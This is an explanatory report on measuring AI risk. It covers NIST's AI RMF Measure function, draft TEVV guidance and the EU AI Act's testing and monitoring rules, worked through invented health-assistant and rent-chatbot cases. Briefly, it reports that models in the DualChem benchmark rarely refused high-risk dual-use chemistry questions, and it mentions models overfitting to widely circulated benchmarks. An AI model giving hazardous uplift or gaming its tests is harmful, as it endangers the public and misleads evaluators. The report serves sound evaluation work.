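# Measuring AI Risks with Laboratory Tests and Field Evidence

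## What it means to measure an AI risk

Measuring an AI risk means estimating how likely an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Developers do much of this before release, using test questions and staged attacks under conditions they control, but any harm usually comes later, when people use the system for their own purposes. Judging a system therefore requires comparing laboratory results with evidence from real use, and unclear terms quickly lead to errors in that comparison. Many of the terms come from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

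### Probability and magnitude

NIST's AI RMF defines risk as a combination of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. NIST adapted this definition from the international standard ISO 31000. NIST does not tell anyone to multiply probability by magnitude. Many people do, but multiplying can give the same score to a system that mildly annoys a million users and a system that very rarely kills a user, and few organisations would want to treat those alike.

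What developers often report is an error rate, which is much less than a risk. Take an invented case. A health assistant answers questions about symptoms, and in testing it fails to recommend urgent care in 2% of emergencies. A pharmacy puts it on its website, where 1 enquiry in 1,000 is a real emergency. A clinic puts it on its out-of-hours line, where the figure is 1 in 20. Suppose that one in five people who get false reassurance wait long enough to come to harm. The expected number of harmful events is then:

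enquiries × share that are emergencies × miss rate × share of misses that lead to harm

| Per month | Pharmacy website | Clinic line |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 500 |
| Missed emergencies (2%) | 0.2 | 10 |
| Harmful events (one miss in five) | 0.04 | 2 |

With the same assistant and the same error rate, the pharmacy can expect one harmful event in about two years and the clinic two every month. The table covers probability but not severity, so a missed stroke and a missed broken wrist each count as one event.

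Only the 2% in that product came from the laboratory. The share of enquiries that are emergencies (the base rate) depends on who calls, and how often a miss leads to harm depends on what callers do next. Both have to be measured where the system is used, or guessed. NIST (2025), in the glossary of its report on the ARIA pilot programme, defines an "impact" as a real-world failure or opportunity that results from a risk. The harm to two callers each month is an impact, while the risk existed before either of them called.

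### Construct, metric and threshold

The health assistant's safety is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly. A metric is a defined quantity that stands in for the construct, such as the percentage of test emergencies the assistant misses. A threshold is the value of the metric at which a decision changes. If the clinic will install the assistant only if it misses fewer than 2% of test emergencies, the threshold is 2%.

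A fairness metric can differ greatly from the construct it is meant to measure. An evaluator might check whether a system's predictions are balanced across demographic groups. NIST points out in the trustworthiness chapter of the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents) that a system can have reasonably balanced predictions and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. Most people would hesitate to call such a system fair, even though it would pass the evaluator's check.

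DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, has a similar gap. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, developed it with a testing centre at NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the researchers wanted to know how much a language model could help a novice with "dual-use" questions, whose answers could serve a good purpose or a dangerous one. Evaluators call this help uplift, and it is the construct. One metric was accuracy on 600 questions, which was generally about 50% across roughly 30 models and about 67% for the best. But accuracy alone cannot measure whether a novice could carry out a synthesis using the model's answers. The researchers also found no sign that models refused more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and models mostly answered even the questions they had recognised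 as dual-use. That result concerns a different construct, how well the safeguards work, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

Organisations must also choose thresholds, which measurement cannot determine. In the trustworthiness chapter, NIST asks them to use human judgment in choosing metrics and "precise threshold values". NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, its term for how much risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. Where no law or industry rule sets one, NIST says organisations should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. Two companies could therefore follow the framework and still disagree about whether to release the same system. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web version of the same chapter, comes closest to setting a fixed limit. It advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely when a system presents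 unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring, but gives no numerical threshold for "unacceptable".

A threshold also has to fit the setting. The clinic in the invented case would need a miss rate of 0.04%, one-fiftieth of the pharmacy's, to do no more harm per month than the pharmacy. A rate that low is hard to confirm by testing. If the assistant caught all of 500 test emergencies, the evaluator could rule out a miss rate of 2% but could not tell 0.04% from 0.2%, because an assistant that misses 0.2% of emergencies would also catch all 500 more than a third of the time.

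### Model, application and use

It also matters whether the evaluator tested a model, an application or an application in use. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An application is what a developer builds on the model, with its own instructions, reference documents, filters and interface. An application in use also includes the people using it, their goals and their circumstances.

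The 2% might apply only to the model. If the clinic adds a filter that passes every mention of chest pain to a nurse, the application as a whole may miss far fewer emergencies. But the filter won't catch a caller who describes a heart attack as "feeling a bit off", so the improvement will be smaller if some callers do this. NIST calls AI systems "socio-technical" because their risks and benefits can arise from the technology together with who operates it, how they use it, the other AI systems it interacts with and the social context.

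Different organisations often hold the information about different levels. In *Framing Risk*, NIST observes that a system's developer often has no information about how others may use it. The deployer may not recognise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. In the invented case, the developer knows the miss rate and the clinic knows or could find out the base rate, so neither can work out the risk alone.

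### From control to realism

Evaluators have four main ways of gathering evidence, listed here from the one that gives them the most control to the one that most closely resembles real use. NIST collectively calls the checks people make on an AI system TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

- In a laboratory evaluation, the evaluator fixes the inputs, the conditions and the scoring. The usual form is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare systems on equal terms.
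- In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, and they can change their approach as they learn what works. A red team can prove that a failure is possible, but its success rate does not tell anyone how often ordinary users will run into that failure.
- A field test is a planned study of people using a system for realistic purposes, in or close to the setting of use. The evaluator still chooses the participants and what to record, but the participants decide what to ask and what to do with the answer.
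- Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system after it has gone into operation, for example from usage logs, complaints or incident reports. The conditions are entirely real, but the evaluator sees only what somebody records, and a caller who goes back to bed on bad advice may leave no trace in the log.

Laboratory tests make it easier to find causes because the evaluator controls the conditions. An evaluator who runs the same 500 emergencies through two versions of the health assistant, with everything else held constant, can attribute a clear difference in results to the software change. In the field, if complaints fall after an update at the clinic, the update may be the reason, or the flu season may have ended. But the 500 test cases include only problems their writers thought of, and real callers will bring others.

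Monitoring can begin only once the system is running, and it detects a harm only after the harm has occurred. For harms that are severe and hard to reverse, evaluators therefore have to rely more on laboratory evaluation and red teaming, even though these methods are furthest from real use.

### The AI RMF and NIST's change of names

Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies throughout the other three. Map covers what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers choosing metrics and testing, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks and with what resources. In the chapter that AGORA reproduces, NIST expects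 most users to set up Govern, start with Map and then move on to Measure or Manage, going back and forth as they learn more, and it adds that the actions under each function are not a checklist. The framework is under revision. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the web version of the framework's opening pages, records that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

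By October 2026, NIST's pages used "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI", and its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the official reason, that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so a NIST document about "SI-driven uplift" is about the same systems as before. The AI RMF keeps its old name on NIST's site.

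### Why the measurements are hard to make

Section 1.2.1 of NIST's AI RMF lists factors that make AI risks difficult to measure. It opens with a caution that being unable to measure a system's risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

The most basic difficulty is that experts have not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses. NIST warns that metrics can be too simple, that people can game them, and that organisations can come to rely on them in unexpected ways. A metric may also reflect the concerns of the institution that developed it more than the harm it is meant to measure. Gaming can happen without bad intent. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on the familiar questions than their general ability warrants. Scale AI kept the DualChem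 questions out of circulation for that reason.

Averages can also mislead, because a harm may fall much harder on one group than another. NIST notes that the people at risk are not always users. If an employer uses AI to screen applications, the applicants bear the consequences even though they don't use the system, so a survey of recruiters' satisfaction would miss any harm to them.

Measuring a risk early in a system's life may give a different result from measuring it later, because systems adapt and some risks stay latent at first. NIST also wants organisations to track emergent risks, which appear only as a system develops or is put to new uses. For the health assistant, a test from January may be a poor guide to the risks in July if the developer has replaced the model in between, or if callers have come to trust it and stopped asking for a second opinion.

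Measuring the risk of a system that replaces or assists people also requires a human baseline, a measure of how well people do the same work. If an assistant misses 2% of emergencies, how alarming that is depends heavily on how many the clinic's nurses missed before it was introduced. If they missed 4%, the assistant may be an improvement. NIST calls such baselines difficult to systematise because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and perform them differently. For example, a nurse on the phone can hear that a caller is short of breath, but an assistant that receives only typed text cannot. Comparing the two on written cases would deprive the nurse of one of her main sources of information.

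Risks are also hard to measure when a system is opaque, either because its workings are difficult to explain or because the developer documented it badly. Many products also contain third-party software or data, which makes measurement harder because the third-party developers may use different risk metrics from the organisation running the product, or may not disclose which metrics they used.

The remaining item on NIST's list is that measuring risks in a laboratory or another controlled environment may yield important insights before deployment, but the results may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. NIST does not estimate how large the difference tends to be, or whether laboratory measurements usually overstate or understate the risk. In the clinic, a laboratory test could overstate the risk by leaving out the nurse behind the chest-pain filter, or understate it by leaving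 out callers who play down their symptoms.

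## How NIST expects developers to choose metrics

The Measure function of the AI RMF sets out 22 outcomes that an organisation should reach, such as having tested a system in conditions like those of its use, but it does not list approved metrics. NIST sorts the outcomes into four groups, Measure 1 to Measure 4. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the framework's online Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome and provides questions for the organisation to answer in its records.

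To illustrate these outcomes, suppose a county welfare office plans to put a chatbot on its website that tells residents whether they probably qualify for help with their rent. A software company builds it on a language model. During the Map function, the office's staff list what could go wrong. The chatbot might encourage people who don't qualify to apply, wasting an afternoon of their time. It might reveal one resident's income to another. It might also tell people who do qualify that they don't, and some of them would give up and lose their homes. The staff rank this last risk as the most significant.

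### Measure 1: from a mapped risk to a metric

Under Measure 1.1, organisations start with the most significant risks identified in Map. The office therefore needs a metric for wrongful refusals, and it chooses the share of eligible residents whom the chatbot tells that they do not qualify. The staff also consider overall accuracy and a satisfaction score but reject both. Overall accuracy would give the same weight to an error that leads to someone losing their home as to one that wastes an afternoon. A satisfaction score would miss residents who believe a wrong answer, since they may leave satisfied. NIST suggests that organisations document how they selected their metrics, including the ones they considered but did not use, so the staff record both rejected metrics and their reasons.

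NIST also suggests defining acceptable limits for performance and planning what to do when a system goes beyond them, but it gives no numbers, so the office needs to set its own. The office finds that its telephone staff wrongly turn away about 5% of eligible callers. It sets the chatbot's limit at 4% and decides that if the rate goes higher, the chatbot will stop refusing anyone by itself and pass doubtful cases to a caseworker.

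NIST wants organisations to document each risk or characteristic that they will not or cannot measure, and to justify not measuring it. The welfare office suspects that a bad experience with the chatbot will put some residents off contacting the office again, but it has no practical way of counting people who stay away, so it records the risk and explains why it can't measure it. Anyone who reads the file later can then distinguish a risk that the office couldn't measure from one that nobody thought of.

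Measure 1.2 is about keeping metrics appropriate as conditions change. NIST suggests assessing the external validity of all measurements, meaning how far a result obtained in one context holds in another. For example, a neighbouring county with different rent rules could not simply adopt the first county's test results, even for identical software. NIST also suggests developing new metrics when the existing ones are not good enough to guide repairs.

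Measure 1.3 concerns who assesses the system. NIST calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors, so a company can meet this outcome with staff from another team. The company should consult users, outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation with a high tolerance for risk may consult fewer people. The suggested actions are stricter and include checking whether testers have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find risks. If the software company is paid on the launch date, its engineers have a reason not to look hard for risks, and the office would do better to have its own caseworkers write the test cases.

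### Measure 2: people and conditions

Measure 2 has 13 subcategories. Subcategories 2.1 and 2.2 cover the records and the people involved in testing, 2.3 and 2.4 cover the conditions, 2.5 to 2.12 cover the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and 2.13 covers the metrics themselves.

Under 2.1, organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools so that others could repeat the test. They can do this in a model card, a standard description of a model and its known limits.

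Measure 2.2 applies when people take part in an evaluation or supply data for it. NIST expects organisations to protect these people, through measures such as informed consent and compensation, and to make sure they represent the population that will use the system. US law requires such protection in federally funded research. NIST acknowledges that collecting data to reflect the full range of a system's operation is often difficult and sometimes impossible. It suggests comparing intended users with actual users and breaking results down by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, ability and region.

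The chatbot is an example of why the breakdown matters. The caseworkers write 1,000 cases, all about residents who qualify, and phrase 100 of them as a person with limited English might.

| Test cases | Eligible residents | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 900 | 13 | 1.4% |
| Limited English | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The chatbot passes with an overall error rate of 2%, half the limit. But if three in ten real users have limited English, instead of one in ten, the same error rates for the two groups give an overall rate of 3.1%. The 7% error rate for users with limited English is also uncertain, because with only 100 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. The office should write more cases for that group before it relies on the figure.

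Measure 2.3 requires organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. They may measure it qualitatively. NIST says that computational testing does not directly evaluate real-world impacts, and that developers can only use it to predict them from an approximation of how people will use the system. It suggests testing before release in conditions like those expected in use, including "non-optimized" ones, and documenting how the test setting differs from the real one.

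The welfare office could recruit 60 residents at public libraries and watch them ask the chatbot about their own rent. Suppose the observers notice that people often leave out facts that every written case included, such as a child who lives with them for half the week. Sixty people are too few to estimate a wrongful refusal rate of a few per cent precisely, but the office would still learn that its test cases were more complete than real questions, and that the 2% is probably optimistic.

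Under Measure 2.4, organisations monitor the system once it is in production. NIST suggests comparing production metrics with the same metrics from testing, setting alerts for shifts in inputs or outputs, and checking outputs against newly collected "ground truth", meaning correct answers established independently. The last suggestion matters most for the chatbot, because the usage log records that the chatbot refused somebody but not whether the refusal was right.

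Three months after launch, the office draws 1,000 conversations at random. Senior caseworkers contact the residents, with their consent, and check their documents. They find that 500 qualified and that the chatbot had refused 30 of those, a rate of 6%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a rate that far above 4%, so the office follows its plan and stops the chatbot from issuing refusals. The real rate may be even higher, because residents who have since lost their homes will be the hardest to reach, and the caseworkers would have to replace them in the sample with people who are easier to find.

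### Measure 2: validity, safety and fairness

Measure 2.5 requires developers to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document where its results stop generalising. NIST warns about using proxies for constructs such as fairness, honesty, "hireability" and the propensity to commit a crime. Teams should demonstrate construct validity, meaning that an indicator measures the concept it is meant to measure. The office's metric is weak in this respect because it treats the senior caseworkers' decisions as the truth. If they misread a rule in the same way as the chatbot, the metric will not count the error. NIST also suggests reporting the variance in results, for example with confidence intervals, and logging attempts to use a system outside its validated range, such as a resident asking the rent chatbot about disability payments.

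For safety, Measure 2.6, NIST sets out a condition for deployment. The organisation demonstrates that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly when people push it beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST suggests several ways to test this:

- putting the system under stress, such as heavy load or changed inputs
- recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses
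- "chaos engineering", which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to learn how the rest responds
- rehearsing the response to an incident and timing it

The statistics to collect include injuries, downtime and response times. A safe failure for the chatbot would be to hand the conversation to a person. When residents write that the bailiffs are coming tomorrow, the office would want to know how often the chatbot hands over and how many minutes pass before a caseworker picks up. A high accuracy score on ordinary questions would not show either. NIST wants the comparison with risk tolerance to continue after release.

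Measure 2.11, on fairness, has the longest list of suggested actions. In the assessment NIST describes, the organisation first identifies the type of harm, such as allocating something unequally, serving some people worse, stereotyping them or leaving them out. It then identifies the groups at risk, including people who belong to several groups at once, and quantifies the harm. NIST suggests using a general fairness metric for this "if appropriate", plus custom metrics that the organisation develops with the affected communities. It also suggests defining in advance what difference between groups is acceptable, and deciding what to do if the difference grows too large.

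In the table above, the gap in wrongful refusals between the two language groups is 5.6 percentage points. The office would not have found this gap by applying a 4% limit to the overall rate. It therefore needs a separate limit on the gap, and NIST gives no figure for that either.

NIST distinguishes three categories of bias, all of which can occur without prejudice. Systemic bias lies in institutions and their practices, such as rent rules that require documents recent immigrants seldom have. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, such as a test set with too few cases in limited English. Human-cognitive bias affects how people use the output, as when a caseworker sees that the chatbot refused someone and doesn't review the case. Metrics computed from the chatbot's answers can reveal statistical bias but not the caseworker's habit. They would also miss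 the problem with the rent rules, because a chatbot that applies an unfair rule correctly makes no error.

The remaining characteristics have subcategories of their own, and the metrics differ in kind as much as in subject.

| Subcategory | A measurement that NIST suggests | What the office could measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 Security and resilience | Time that an attacker needs to get past a safeguard | Hours until a hired tester extracts another resident's data |
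| 2.8 Transparency and accountability | Statistics on overrides, complaints and response times | Share of refusals that caseworkers reverse |
| 2.9 Explanation | Tests of explanations with end users | Share of refused residents who can say which rule excluded them |
| 2.10 Privacy | How easily someone could identify an individual in the data | Number of residents whom a published log would expose |
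| 2.12 Environmental impact | Energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions | Electricity per 1,000 conversations |

Measure 2.13 calls for evaluating the metrics themselves. NIST suggests reviewing whether each metric still helps the organisation find and remove errors, and whether users and affected communities consider it acceptable. It also recommends considering plain description instead of overly complex methods. If the company had tuned the chatbot on the same 1,000 cases for a year, a falling error rate on those cases would be weak evidence that it had improved more generally, and the office should write new ones.

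### Measures 3 and 4: tracking and feedback

Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time, including unanticipated ones. NIST suggests comparing the AI system with human performance and with simpler models. For example, a web form with ten fixed questions might wrongly reject fewer eligible residents than the chatbot does, at a fraction of the cost, but the office won't find out unless it tests the form too.

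For risks that current techniques cannot measure, NIST suggests learning about them through research with users, appeals against faulty outputs, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report faults. Organisations also build complaints and appeals into their metrics. NIST suggests measuring how many people know they can give feedback and how many do. If hardly any residents have noticed the complaints link, the office can learn very little about the chatbot from a month with two complaints.

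Under Measure 4, organisations check how well their measurements work, drawing on experts and users in the setting where the system operates. NIST advises collecting feedback where users feel able to express doubts openly, so a meeting run by the manager who bought the system is probably unsuitable. Under Measure 4.2, organisations combine this feedback with the results from Measure 2 to determine whether the system is working within its "pre-defined operational limits". Under Measure 4.3, they record measurable improvements *or declines*, based on consultation and field data. Suppose the welfare office stops letting the chatbot refuse people. A new sample then puts wrongful refusals at 3%, but the average wait for a caseworker has grown from two days to five. Both numbers belong in the record, because the longer wait may also cause somebody to lose their home.

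### The pending revision

NIST will update the Playbook after it revises the AI RMF, according to a notice on the Playbook page. NIST described the revision as still in progress in August 2026 and does not appear to have released it by early December.

The revision's effect on measurement therefore has to be inferred from the references that the White House told NIST to remove. The most likely cuts to the Measure function are the subcategory on environmental impact, parts of the subcategory on fairness, and the suggestions that organisations keep a demographically diverse team. These cuts would not obviously require NIST to drop the comparison of error rates between groups, which is a way of finding where a system fails. If NIST did drop it, a developer who followed the new text could report the chatbot's 2% without discovering the 7%.

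### Two drafts on designing an evaluation

NIST has meanwhile been working on more detailed guidance on how to design an evaluation. Its *Outline* (2025) is the plan for a standard on TEVV. NIST intends to write a "zero draft", a preliminary but thorough text, and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in the AI work of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than any other contributor. The work is slow, and NIST was still inviting suggestions on the TEVV draft when it updated its project page at the end of July 2026 (NIST, 2025). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that NIST's AI consortium has a task group for the draft.

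The outline distinguishes four terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation is the general term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, and it follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The software company can verify the chatbot against the county's written specification, but to validate it, the company must also know how the office and its residents will use it. A vendor's report of test results may therefore include no validation.

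In the outline, NIST acknowledges several limits to evaluation. Formal verification of large models, meaning a mathematical proof that they meet their specification, is not generally achievable. Results are often probabilities, and they go out of date as the system or its surroundings change. Some heavily debated objectives, such as ethical behaviour, may never be fully assessable. Defining the concept being measured more narrowly can make results more reliable but less informative. As an example of a bad definition, NIST describes an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model. Its findings would leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they would not measure the system's security. For these reasons, NIST wants reports to explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, how far the results generalise, and why they put one objective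 ahead of another.

The second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), came out for comment on 7 August 2026 under the number NIST AI 200-2. It is a method for building an assessment to suit one organisation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages:

1. *Articulate and organize*: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
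2. *Define and construct*: it decides what to measure and how.
3. *Apply and measure*: it carries out the measurements.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate*: it works out what the evidence means for the decision it has to make.

The finished assessment is the "TEVV-Athlon". The AI system goes through a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes Blocks as targeted measurement domains, so one Block for the chatbot could be how well it serves people with limited English. NIST's draft also includes an example TEVV-Athlon and practical guidance on conducting one. According to Marks, the draft warns that optimising a system for a particular benchmark may reveal little about how it will perform in the real world, and recommends several complementary methods, including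 real-world testing.

Of the two drafts, the standard would set the vocabulary and governance that an evaluation needs, while the TEVV-Athlon is a procedure that a single organisation could run from start to finish. Both start from the organisation's objectives, whereas Measure 1 starts from the risks in Map. This difference could matter if, for example, the county's main objective is to reduce phone calls. A chatbot that wrongly tells people they don't qualify will reduce calls, so an evaluation built around that objective alone would count the chatbot's worst fault as part of its success. NIST tries to guard against this. The TEVV-Athlon's stated purpose includes minimising negative impacts, and the 2025 outline calls for input from interested parties such as users. But an organisation using either draft would be wise to write its mapped risks into its objectives first.

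### Whether flexibility lets developers flatter themselves

Neither the Measure function nor the two drafts prescribe metrics or limits for every system, so developers could choose ones that make their products look good. In the office's sample of 1,000 chatbot conversations, 500 residents qualified and the chatbot wrongly refused 30 of them. If it also wrongly encouraged 10 of the other 500, it made 40 errors in total, and the company could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 96%. The company could also propose a limit of 7% on wrongful refusals after learning that the rate was 6%.

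NIST explains in the outline that it allows flexibility because methods are changing too fast, and systems and their uses vary too much, for a standard to be specific. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, likewise contrasts the TEVV-Athlon with "one-size-fits-all tests". Marks, a consultant on governance, risk and compliance, argues that flexibility "is not a weakness that compliance departments need to correct". Drawing on experience in technology risk assessment, Marks says that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk, and that a fixed list of tests would encourage this.

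NIST seems to be right to let developers choose their own metrics. If it prescribed one metric for all advice chatbots, that metric would probably be some form of accuracy, and the rent chatbot would pass. The rent chatbot needs a separate metric for wrongful refusals because a wrong "no" can lead to someone losing their home. For a chatbot that tells people which wild mushrooms they can eat, the dangerous error is a wrong "yes", so no single metric suits both. A developer could also use an official metric to hide a product's flaws at least as easily as one it chose itself.

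That argument doesn't extend to the procedure. NIST could leave the choice of metric open and still ask every developer to fix the metric and the limit before testing, and to publish the metrics it rejected. The Playbook partly does this by calling for a record of unused metrics and mentioning "pre-defined" limits. But the record protects people only if someone with no stake in the product reads it. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders have no right to see the record, and the assessors can be colleagues of the people who built the product.

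Buyers can make up for some of this. Marks would want four questions answered before relying on an evaluation: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. Unlike a resident whom the chatbot has turned away, the county can ask the software company these questions before signing. If it did, the company would have to provide its rate of wrongful refusals or admit that it had never measured it.

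In 2025 NIST asked reviewers of the outline whether it was right to leave specific methods to an appendix. In 2026 it requested comments on the TEVV-Athlon's flexibility and on kinds of testing that it does not adequately address. It invited responses from both writers and readers of evaluation reports, including procurement specialists, and the comment period closed on 6 October. More specific rules may be easier to write for one sector at a time, because a lender knows what kinds of decision its system will make, while NIST has to write for lenders, hospitals and welfare offices at once. The Cloud Security Alliance points to a risk management framework for AI in financial services that the US Treasury released in February 2026. It has 230 control objectives, though these are not limits on error rates.

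## What European law and international standards require

The European Union has made some of what NIST recommends compulsory. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies its most detailed testing requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

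If the company that built the rent chatbot sold it to a European city, the chatbot would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. The company would be the provider and the city would be the deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of their duties until December 2027.

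### Setting limits before testing

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product exists. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, such as a caseworker copying the chatbot's refusal into an official decision. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. It does not cover, for example, residents losing their homes because the city takes months to answer appeals.

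The provider must test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a limit that allows for chance. The chatbot's limit on wrongful refusals is 4%. If the company requires only that the rate in the test be below 4%, the chatbot can pass with 39 wrongful refusals in 1,000 eligible test cases, though its true rate may well be higher than 4%. If the company requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below 4%, the chatbot can wrongly refuse at most 29. Applied to the 100 cases phrased in limited English alone, the stricter rule would allow none. The company may adopt either rule, since Article 9 contains no confidence level, list of metrics or numerical limit.

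Even so, a company that has to fix its limit first can't choose a lenient one after seeing the results.

Once the provider has taken its measures, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this. For most Annex III systems it will be the provider, which carries out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones such as facial recognition may need an outside assessor.

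Article 9 also lets a provider rely on laboratory tests alone before release, because its wording is that testing "may" include real-world conditions.

### Declaring accuracy to the buyer

Under *Article 15*, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lives. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The city would therefore get at least one figure without asking, though it might be an unhelpful one, such as the chatbot's 96% overall accuracy. The word "relevant" gives the city some grounds to object to such a figure. Article 13, which covers the content of the instructions, also requires performance figures for specific groups where appropriate, so the company might have to disclose the 7% error rate for people with limited English.

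Providers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. A chatbot that learned from its own conversations could learn to predict that people with limited English seldom qualify, only because it had turned many of them away.

The Act leaves measurement methods to others. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology institutes, which specialise in the science of measurement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper meant to inform that work, describes a gap between the Act's legal terms and machine-learning research. Computer scientists can measure accuracy in dozens of ways, and the Act's phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" does not specify which one to use.

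### Testing on real people before release

A provider that wants field evidence before release can run a test under Article 60. The provider writes a plan covering the objectives, methods, population and duration, and sends it to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months, and up to six more if the provider notifies the authority beforehand and explains why it needs the extra time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the provider is liable for any damage the test causes.

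Participants must give informed consent. Under *Article 61*, the company must tell them the purpose, conditions and expected duration of the test, whom to contact, and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. It must also tell them that they can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

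The remaining safeguard is that a provider may run the test only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A caseworker can easily overrule a refusal by the chatbot, but nobody can reverse the health assistant's advice once a caller with a heart attack has followed it and gone back to bed. The clinic would probably need a nurse to check each answer before the caller acted on it, and then the test could not show how callers respond to unchecked advice.

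These rules protect participants, but they also affect the evidence. Residents who read and sign a consent form are probably more confident with official language than those who don't, so the test may understate wrongful refusals unless the company recruits to correct for this. A six-month test may also end before a wrong answer leads to an eviction. A good result under Article 60 would therefore be stronger evidence about the chatbot's error rate than about the harm its errors cause.

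Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states permit similar tests for products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft. By 2 August 2027, each member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for trying out new systems.

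### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse field evidence on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data must be good enough to tell whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, so the provider can't just wait for complaints. Some of the data may come from deployers, which must monitor the system and inform the provider of risks under Article 26. This could allow the developer's error rate to be combined with the deployer's base rate.

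Providers must then use what they learn in their risk management under Article 9. If the city's caseworkers find that the chatbot wrongly refuses 6% of eligible residents, the company has to reassess the risk even though its laboratory tests found a rate of 2%. According to *Recital 155* in the Act's preamble, monitoring lets providers take "any possible corrective action in a timely manner".

The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. However, two companies selling similar chatbots may then count wrongful refusals differently, and a city could not compare their figures.

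Serious incidents have a separate procedure. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report to the authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The latest dates run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

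- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
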